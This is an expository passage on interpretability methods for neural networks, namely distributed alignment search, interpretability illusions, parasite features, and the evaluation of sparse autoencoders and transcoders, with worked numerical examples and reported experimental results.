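Belrose and colleagues fitted the tuned lens first and then tested its directions by removing them from the network. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) combines the two steps by fitting directions in an activation so that copying their values from one input to another changes the network's output in a chosen way. Because training selects directions for their effect during an intervention, it can find directions that the network never uses on its own. This can happen even though the original network produces every output, which seems to avoid the main risk of a surrogate.

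### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from an algorithm that solves the same task as the network. Their smallest example computes "p and q". The algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, and returns true if both are true. The network receives x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes

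h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88.

The network represents p in a direction of its own, but that direction is not a single neuron. Patching single neurons therefore wrongly suggests that the network does not keep p and q apart as the algorithm does. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying V₁ from the source makes the algorithm answer true, but copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers false. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate it forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers true, as the algorithm does.

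DAS searches for such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. The algorithm runs on a base input with one variable copied from a source input. Its answer becomes the target.
3. The network runs on both inputs. DAS rotates the two activations, copies the coordinates assigned to that variable from source to base, rotates the result back and lets the later layers run.
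4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, over many pairs of inputs, to bring the network's output closer to the target. The network's weights stay fixed.

The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the answers match for every swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network under that alignment. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a method that also learns the number of dimensions, so it no longer has to be chosen in the first step.

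Geiger and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on a harder task. Given four objects w, x, y and z, it had to determine whether "w = x" and "y = z" have the same truth value. In the first layer, DAS matched the network to an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, with an IIA of 1.00 in the best setting. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 0.60, and guessing gives 0.50. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored at most 0.55, so DAS did not find a match for every algorithm it was given.

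A perfect IIA can leave open what the directions encode. In a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second rotation then split that part of the activation into representations of the two words' identities, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The directions therefore encoded the two words separately, not a judgement about whether one implies the other. The same kind of split failed for the equality network, where it scored about 0.51.

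### An effect through an unused route

Suppose an activation is (c, d), where c is 1 or −1 depending on some concept and d is 0 on all real inputs. The network outputs d, and no later layer reads c. Patching along a single direction v, a vector of length 1, gives

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

If the source is (1, 0), the base is (−1, 0) and v is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the dot products with v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The patch therefore adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). The output moves from 0 to 1, as it would if the network used the concept. But the output stays at 0 when we patch c alone, which gives (1, 0), patch d alone, which gives (−1, 0), or replace the entire activation, which gives (1, 0). The projection onto v differs between the inputs because of c, and changing it affects the output because of d. Only the patch links the two, by changing d based on a difference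 in c.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this effect, which they call an interpretability illusion, in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Wang and colleagues had earlier found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the MLP.

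The hidden activations have 3,072 dimensions but the MLP's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are like c and affect nothing later. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part inside these unread dimensions and a part outside them. Every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so there they used the directions that the three main name-copying heads do not read. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. At 0 per cent the log-odds are unchanged, and above 100 per cent they favour the wrong name on average.

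| What they patched | In the MLP (per cent) | In the residual stream (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only its part that later components read | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only its part that they do not read | 0 | 13.9 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model get the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect remains when that part is removed and when the whole activation is patched. The residual stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So the same DAS procedure found a plausible signal in the residual stream and a spurious one in the MLP.

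Makelov and colleagues tested the spurious direction on names and sentence templates absent from its training data, so memorization does not explain its effect. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal.

### What remains in dispute

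Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of patches. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached an IIA of around 85 per cent on a reasoning task in another language model, Alpaca. A large percentage change in log-odds can also be a tiny change in confidence. If a model's confidence in one of two names falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the log-odds halve but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reasonably answered that several components often share a signal, so three with effects as large as the MLP direction's would be enough to change the answer.

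Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change facts, for example making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. This is a good objection to the experiment on facts, but it does not apply to the experiment on names.

Their main argument is that the test of removing the unread part can reject a genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues illustrated the illusion with a network whose hidden units are (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should be genuine. Wu and colleagues split it into an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the rest from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect, so the direction fails the test.

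This result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their case, but here it does the opposite. The readable part of this network's illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, points the same way, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, so the illusory direction keeps more of its effect than the genuine one does. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, with or without rescaling. It does work for the (c, d) activation, where the readable part is d and d never varies on real inputs.

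Makelov and colleagues concede that it is artificial to call one direction genuine in their small network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. One can redescribe the (c, d) activation in a similar way. Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), so one could say that the network has two routes for the concept, which push the output in opposite directions and always cancel. Measuring the output cannot rule out this description.

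The two groups broadly agree on the measurements, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast, with an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They disagree on whether such hidden routes belong in an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard the routes as facts about the geometry of activations, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between communicating components contains two real routes that exactly cancel, and the result with random weights supports them. Under either description, the concept does not affect the output of the (c, d) network in ordinary use.

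The surrogate in DAS is the algorithm, not the projection. According to Wu and colleagues, a higher IIA gives more confidence in reasoning about the algorithm "as a stand-in for the low-level neural model". The rotation translates between the algorithm and the network. "Swapping this direction changes the answer" is a claim about the original network, whereas "the network computes this variable" applies a claim about the algorithm to the network.

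### Maps that can match any algorithm

Causal abstraction does not require the translation to be a rotation. Any map will do if it has an inverse, so that a researcher can convert an activation into new coordinates, swap some of them and convert it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

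- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs. The map can work as a lookup table because no two inputs share an activation. Each activation therefore identifies its input, and a flexible enough map can assign a separate coordinate to any variable the algorithm would compute from that input. After a swap, the inverse map has to return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then computes the algorithm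 itself, much as the large MLP probe computed some of the grammar attributed to ELMo.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using small invertible neural networks. On the equality task, linear maps scored much worse in the last of the three layers, as in the original DAS experiments, whereas nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in all three. The conclusion that the equalities are hard to find in the last layer therefore depends on using linear maps. On randomly initialized networks, which cannot do the task, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent.

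They then tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the task with the two names. Only the two larger models learn this task, but nonlinear maps gave an IIA of about 100 per cent for randomly initialized models of every size. The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

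On the equality task, the algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50 per cent with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training data. Testing on new inputs is therefore a good way to detect a lookup table, but it would not have exposed the illusion in GPT-2, where the direction also worked on new names.

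The dilemma in the title is that a researcher who allows any map will find variables that are not there, but restricting the map means assuming something about how networks store information. Some information does not seem to lie along straight lines, so a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arrange days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

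### How much the restriction to linear maps achieves

*Parasite Features*, a November 2026 follow-up by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, shows that linear maps can also find variables that are not in the network. A *parasite feature* combines a direction that separates the inputs with one that steers the output, although the network does not connect the two. The illusion in GPT-2 is a special case of a parasite feature. In general, neither direction has to be unread or inactive, because the network may use both for other purposes.

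In the (c, d) example, it matters whether a linear map may stretch as well as rotate. If v makes an angle θ with the c axis, patching along it moves d by sin 2θ, which is never more than 1. If the network's answer changed only when d passed 3, patching along a rotated axis could never change it. But an invertible linear map can use the coordinates (c, d − kc) for any number k. The base (−1, 0) then becomes (−1, k). Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (1, k), and converting back gives c = 1 and d = 2k. With k = 2, d is 4 and the answer changes.

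Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature if suitable separating and steering directions exist and each class of inputs is compact enough that swaps within the class don't change the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

Their first experiment used a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They fitted a rotation to the model Pythia-1B, followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one of the resulting coordinates made the subject's gender strongly influence the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

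The second experiment is more worrying because its variable, the carry in addition, is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If we replace that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should change from 91 to 81. A published benchmark had proposed this variable for Llama-3.1-8B, but rotations failed to find it, while the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Ablating the two dimensions found by that map lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1. The result is poor evidence that the model normally uses these two dimensions to add, although it may compensate for their loss, as Sutter and colleagues note, or may store the carry nonlinearly elsewhere.

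They also moved activations to many points in the plane of the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. For both parasite features, the two classes of inputs differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The (c, d) activation fails this check because its real values, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both give an output of 0.

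This supports Makelov and colleagues' side of the dispute but does not settle it. Sutter and colleagues call a combination of causally unrelated directions "inherently unfaithful", but define "unrelated" only informally. The first experiment does not depend on a precise definition, because gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English. The carry is obviously related to the answer, so that case is much harder to settle by definition.

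*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse, that is evidence about the effect of the change under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the related problem of interventions that push activations away from the values the network normally produces, as the patch to (0, 1) did.

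Restricting the maps to linear ones, and preferably to rotations, rules out most lookup tables. Without this restriction, a perfect score is possible on a network that has learned nothing. But the restriction does not fully solve the problem. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task with names than the Pythia model itself did. Geiger and colleagues also found that DAS could raise the IIA of random networks on the equality task once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a larger layer offers more random structure to search.

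Linearity also doesn't show that the network uses the direction in an ordinary run. Two of the experiments above suggest easy ways to check this. Patching the whole activation showed that GPT-2 doesn't normally use the MLP direction, and ablating the dimensions learned for the carry cast doubt on whether Llama uses them.

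## Does a sparse autoencoder describe the activations or replace them?

Distributed alignment search tests for a variable that a researcher has already named. Researchers often don't know which variables to name, and then they use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Surveys disagree about whether an SAE is a stand-in for the network. Both answers are consistent with its equations, which define a list of directions and also a substitute activation.

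### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is a *latent*, and its direction is one column of the matrix D. The function σ sets most latents to zero, so ĥ is the sum of a few directions and a constant c. In the original design σ is ReLU, and training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimize the average of

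‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents and λ sets the price of activity. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Researchers report the average number of active latents as L₀.

The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for the 2,304 numbers in an activation of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They set L₀ between 80 and 320.

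The |x| network shows why sparsity is attractive. Its first principal component is h₁ − h₂, which carries none of the information needed to compute the output. An SAE with one latent for each hidden unit also uses only one direction at a time, but it can use one for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, so it keeps all the information. The penalty makes the reconstruction slightly too small, though. With λ = 0.1 and c = 0, the quantity (h − z)² + 0.1z is smallest at z = h − 0.05, so for an input of 0.7 the SAE returns (0.65, 0) instead of (0.7, 0). Researchers call this *shrinkage*, and the newer designs largely avoid it.

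### Running the network on the reconstruction

A researcher can record the latents while the network runs on h as usual, or *splice* the SAE into the network, which means passing ĥ to the next layer in place of h. With the SAE above spliced in, the |x| network outputs 0.65 for an input of 0.7.

For language models, the usual score is the *loss recovered*. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, define it as

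(H₀ − H_spliced) / (H₀ − H_original),

where H is the model's prediction loss and H₀ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. Suppose the loss is 3 originally, 3.35 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The SAE then recovers 95 per cent. Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros. If that gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers only 82.5 per cent. A high percentage may therefore mostly reflect a harsh baseline.

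Another score is the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without splicing. It detects changes that can cancel out in the average loss, such as better predictions for some tokens and worse ones for others.

The difference e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. Adding it back to ĥ restores h exactly, so a researcher can change one latent and leave everything else in h alone. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) edited both the real activation and the reconstruction, and got worse results with the reconstruction. Circuit graphs keep the error as a separate node for a similar reason.

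Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error contains, using about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models. They fitted a linear map from h to e, which explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, averaged over its coordinates, depending on the SAE. A linear map from h to the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that length. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Shrinkage can't account for this. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but if shrinkage were the only cause of the predictable error, the predicted error would point in the same direction as h, and its cosine similarity with h was only about 0.5.

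Wider SAEs reduced the predictable part of the error. In the middle layers, the rest hardly changed with width at the same sparsity, and large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote a fitted curve for the share of variance left unexplained: 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317. This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for a million. The 18.6 per cent that would remain at unlimited width is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might leave less unexplained.

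Both parts of the error contain information the network uses. When Engels and colleagues added either part to the reconstruction before splicing, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added. They also cite an earlier finding that an SAE's error raises the loss more than a random vector of the same length does. That gap disappears if the random vector points in the direction of the difference between two real activations. So the errors lie in directions that affect the loss more than arbitrary ones do, but they are not unusually harmful.

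### How much can a description be forgiven?

Olah would tolerate many flaws in a description of the activations as long as each latent has one meaning, because its features are only a basis for the activations. But a dictionary with more directions than dimensions is not strictly a basis, since a basis gives every point exactly one set of coordinates and the extra directions allow several. For example, the point (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but if the dictionary also contains the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the point is also √2 times that direction. The sparsity penalty is 2 for the first description and 1.41 for the second. Which latents are active therefore depends on the penalty and the encoder as well as on the activation.

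*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of encoder also limits which concepts an SAE can find. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs suit concepts that a linear classifier can separate. A TopK SAE keeps only the k latents with the largest values, which suits concepts whose activations differ in angle and that all need the same number of latents.

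Some concepts don't fit these assumptions. Suppose a network stores a quantity along one direction, and a concept applies only when the quantity is between 1 and 2. A ReLU latent that reads this direction and is active at 1.5 is also active at every higher value or at every lower one, so no single latent can isolate the concept. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which doesn't fit either, because a circle takes two dimensions and a direction has only one. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions, on both synthetic data and real activations, and concluded that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". Their own SAE design, built for such concepts, recovered some that the others had missed.

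These positions conflict less than they seem to. Olah's claim is about what people can learn from a good set of latents, and the objection is about what the set lacks. We can learn something about Hebrew text from a latent that is active on it, even if the same SAE handles weekdays badly. But if an SAE has no latent for some concept, the SAE's design, width or penalty could explain the absence.

### Exact reconstruction with the wrong units

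A latent that exists can also mislead. Shi and colleagues work through an example from Chanin and colleagues of *absorption*, in which one latent encodes a feature that another would otherwise encode. Let w₁ be the direction for "this word starts with S" and w₂ the direction for the word "short". They have length 1 and are at right angles. Since "short" starts with S, the second feature never occurs without the first. Suppose 70 per cent of words have neither feature, 20 per cent have only the first, and 10 per cent have both.

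The obvious SAE gives each feature its own latent. We can change it by an amount δ between 0 and 1, so that latent 1 reads the activation along w₁ − δw₂ and writes w₁, while latent 2 reads along w₂ and writes w₂ + δw₁.

| Activation | Share of words | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | 20% | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| w₁ + w₂ | 10% | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ |

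The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average penalty, in units of λ, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 − δ), which falls from 0.4 at δ = 0 to 0.3 at δ = 1. Training therefore favours δ = 1, where latent 1 is zero on the word "short", over the obvious dictionary. Most SAEs fix the length of each column of D at 1, so latent 2 has to equal √2 on "short" instead of 1, but the penalty still falls from 0.4 to 0.34.

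Even at δ = 1, the reconstruction contains exactly the right amount of w₁, so a linear probe for the first letter would work perfectly on it. The dictionary as a whole describes the activation correctly, but someone reading the latents one at a time would conclude that the activation for "short" does not encode its first letter. Olah's forgiveness therefore applies to the whole description but not to each latent separately. The example has only two features, at right angles, so absorption does not require an overcrowded activation.

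Shi and colleagues report a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that tracked words beginning with S quite well was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Ablating the second latent lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to wrong letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary are trained to work on their own, reduced one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance.

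Exact reconstruction also does not determine which directions a sparse autoencoder learns. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed inputs on which a single feature is active. When there are more latents than features, many dictionaries reconstruct these inputs perfectly. They give an example with four true features in which none of the dictionary's learned directions matches a true feature.

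How often training ends at such a solution depends on the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a direction as found if a latent matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43 per cent and the other three SAE designs tested found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

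Yet Tang and colleagues found that BatchTopK recovered 85 per cent of known directions under a stricter standard, a similarity above 0.95. Their test was far less crowded, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and used 16 latents per feature. Nobody knows how crowded a real language model's activations are, so we can't apply either percentage to one.

In language models, the size of a feature affects whether an SAE finds it, because reconstruction error favours large features even where the network relies equally on small ones. Makelov and colleagues studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small whose queries carry two names, the correct one to output and one the model should avoid. Ablating either name changed the output by a similar amount, but their SAEs found many latents for the correct name and few for the other, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers artificially shrank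 the correct name's vectors, the SAEs found more latents for the other name.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can check how much of an SAE's score depends on what it has learned by restricting what it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with its encoder. In the third, each decoder direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Everything else trained normally.

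They compared the versions on four tests. Explained variance measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. For automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, and a second uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new examples. The editing test swaps some latents for the word "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but doesn't change its answer that Parisians speak French.

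| Test | Fully trained SAE | Directions held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These near-ties are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because this dictionary still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 per cent of its squared length along a direction learned in training. The SAEs with completely fixed parts are a cleaner control, and they did worse on two measures. Fixing the decoder lowered explained variance to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, while fixing the encoder lowered them to 0.60 and 0.63. Probing scores barely fell, and at one sparsity level the SAE with a fixed decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out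 that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Automated interpretability is the most worrying of the four, because people rely on descriptions to decide what a latent is. One latent in the handicapped SAEs responded to words for kindness and other good qualities, which looks like a meaningful finding. Shi and colleagues cite an older experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found one in 80 per cent of cases for single neurons and 82 per cent for random directions, but in only 14 per cent for random sets of sentences. A pattern in the top examples is therefore real information about the text, but poor evidence that the network uses that direction.

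### A board game as an answer key

Another control trains an ordinary SAE on an untrained network. This works best when researchers can list in advance what a trained network should represent. Karvonen and colleagues used small transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, and linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

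They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. *Coverage* is how well the best latent for each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", detects that fact, averaged over all the facts. *Board reconstruction* is how well the whole position can be rebuilt from the latents that are right at least 95 per cent of the time about some fact. The table gives the best scores, where 1 is perfect.

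| Model and method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs picked up something the network had learned. But their coverage was only about half that of the probes, so for many facts no single latent was a good detector, even where several latents together revealed the position. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the correct answers.

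A score can be misleading even when the correct answers are known. Shi and colleagues report that board reconstruction scored 0.52 at the first layer of the chess model, where probes find little information about the board. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, and leaving those squares out reduced the score to 0.01.

The random-network control is harder to interpret for ordinary text, where nobody has a list of correct features. On one language benchmark, a score for how well latents separate concepts was higher for a random transformer than for a trained one. But that score is relative to how well probes do on the same network, and the random network's probes did much worse to begin with.

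### Where trained dictionaries win

Makelov and colleagues tested whether latents can be used to control a known mechanism. They used a task where GPT-2 Small has to choose the correct one of two names, the same task as in the dispute over distributed alignment search. The attention heads involved pass on the names and their order.

They first built a dictionary by hand. The direction for "the first name is Mary", for instance, is the average activation over all such sentences minus the overall average. Swapping one of these directions for another usually had the same effect as patching in the activation from a sentence that differed in that respect, with agreement above 80 per cent. They then used this dictionary as the standard for judging the SAEs. For each sentence, a search procedure chose a few latents to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to that of the other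 sentence.

Editing two to six latents in SAEs trained on sentences of this type could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name the model should output. SAEs with a fixed random decoder did much worse on the same sentences. So training clearly helped on this test, which measures whether editing a few latents can produce a specific change in behaviour.

But SAEs trained on general web text, as they usually are, did no better than those with random decoders. Edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and some removed nearly the whole reconstruction. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might score higher. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose dictionary contains latents suited to controlling a particular task.

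One reason may be that ordinary training assigns latents to directions that have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Braun and colleagues between an ordinary SAE and an *end-to-end* SAE, which is trained to keep the network's output probabilities the same after splicing. The version compared here was also trained to reproduce later activations. The ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster around one high-variance direction, and the end-to-end SAE had two. At positions after the first token, replacing the activation's value along this direction with a value from another input barely changed the output.

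With the same number of active latents, splicing in the end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than half as much as splicing in an SAE trained to reconstruct activations. It is a better replacement because its training puts less weight on matching the activation. When Braun and colleagues trained only on the output probabilities, the latents varied between training runs, and information took a different route through the later layers than in the original model. This training makes the SAE a surrogate by design, much like the tuned lens, and it is judged by its fidelity.

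### Another seed, another width

If latents were the network's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn them again. Shi and colleagues summarize several tests of this. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents from different random seeds and found that 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't reappear tend to respond to rare, superficial features of the text. Together they occupy much the same subspace in every run, but their axes within it seem to differ from seed to seed.

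Width changes the units more. Leask and colleagues took a 49,152-latent SAE for GPT-2 and trained a second, smaller SAE on its decoder directions. The smaller SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, using about four active latents for each. A latent in a wide SAE may therefore be a combination of simpler ones, just as the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 combines two axes. They tested only the decoder directions, so the result doesn't show whether the network uses the combination or its parts as a unit.

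No width avoids the problem, either. Narrow SAEs merge features that often occur together, and wide ones split features up. In a constructed example from a later version of Makelov and colleagues' study, the data had only two true features, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. In the chess and Othello models, SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, although the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not distinguish them.

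### Instrument or surrogate?

Suppose a company monitors a chatbot by raising an alarm whenever a certain latent exceeds a threshold. The SAE doesn't alter the chatbot's computation, and the latent is a fixed function of the chatbot's real activations. Here the SAE is a measuring instrument, like a probe, and the company can test it by counting missed cases and false alarms on labelled conversations. Absorption would show up as missed cases. The SAE may not be the best instrument available. Shi and colleagues report a comparison on 500 named concepts in which probes and other supervised methods detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. The main advantage of an SAE is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

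The SAE is also an instrument when a researcher adds a multiple of one latent's direction to the real activation and lets the original layers compute the output. The SAE supplies only the direction, so the result shows how the original network behaves under that change. As with any other learned direction, the result may not show how the network ordinarily uses it.

If researchers replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and leave out the reconstruction error, the SAE becomes a surrogate for the activation. The output then comes from an altered network, and loss recovered measures how closely that network's average loss matches the original's. A circuit found in the altered network may depend on the replacement.

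An SAE can also be a surrogate without splicing, when someone studies its dictionary to find out which features the network has, how many there are, or whether one is missing. The activations only partly determine the answers, which also depend on the SAE's design, penalty, width and sometimes seed. Confirming that the network has a separate feature for the word *short* therefore requires a second SAE, though confirming that a latent is active on a particular sentence does not. If the feature disappears in a dictionary of another width, it probably existed only in the first dictionary.

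## How are parts of a language model replaced by simpler ones, and how well do they match?

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so a researcher can run it in place of the MLP. When a researcher instead feeds a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction back into a network, the network's own layers still do all the computing.

### A sparse copy of an MLP

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder for an MLP with input x as

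z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

and train it to minimize the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

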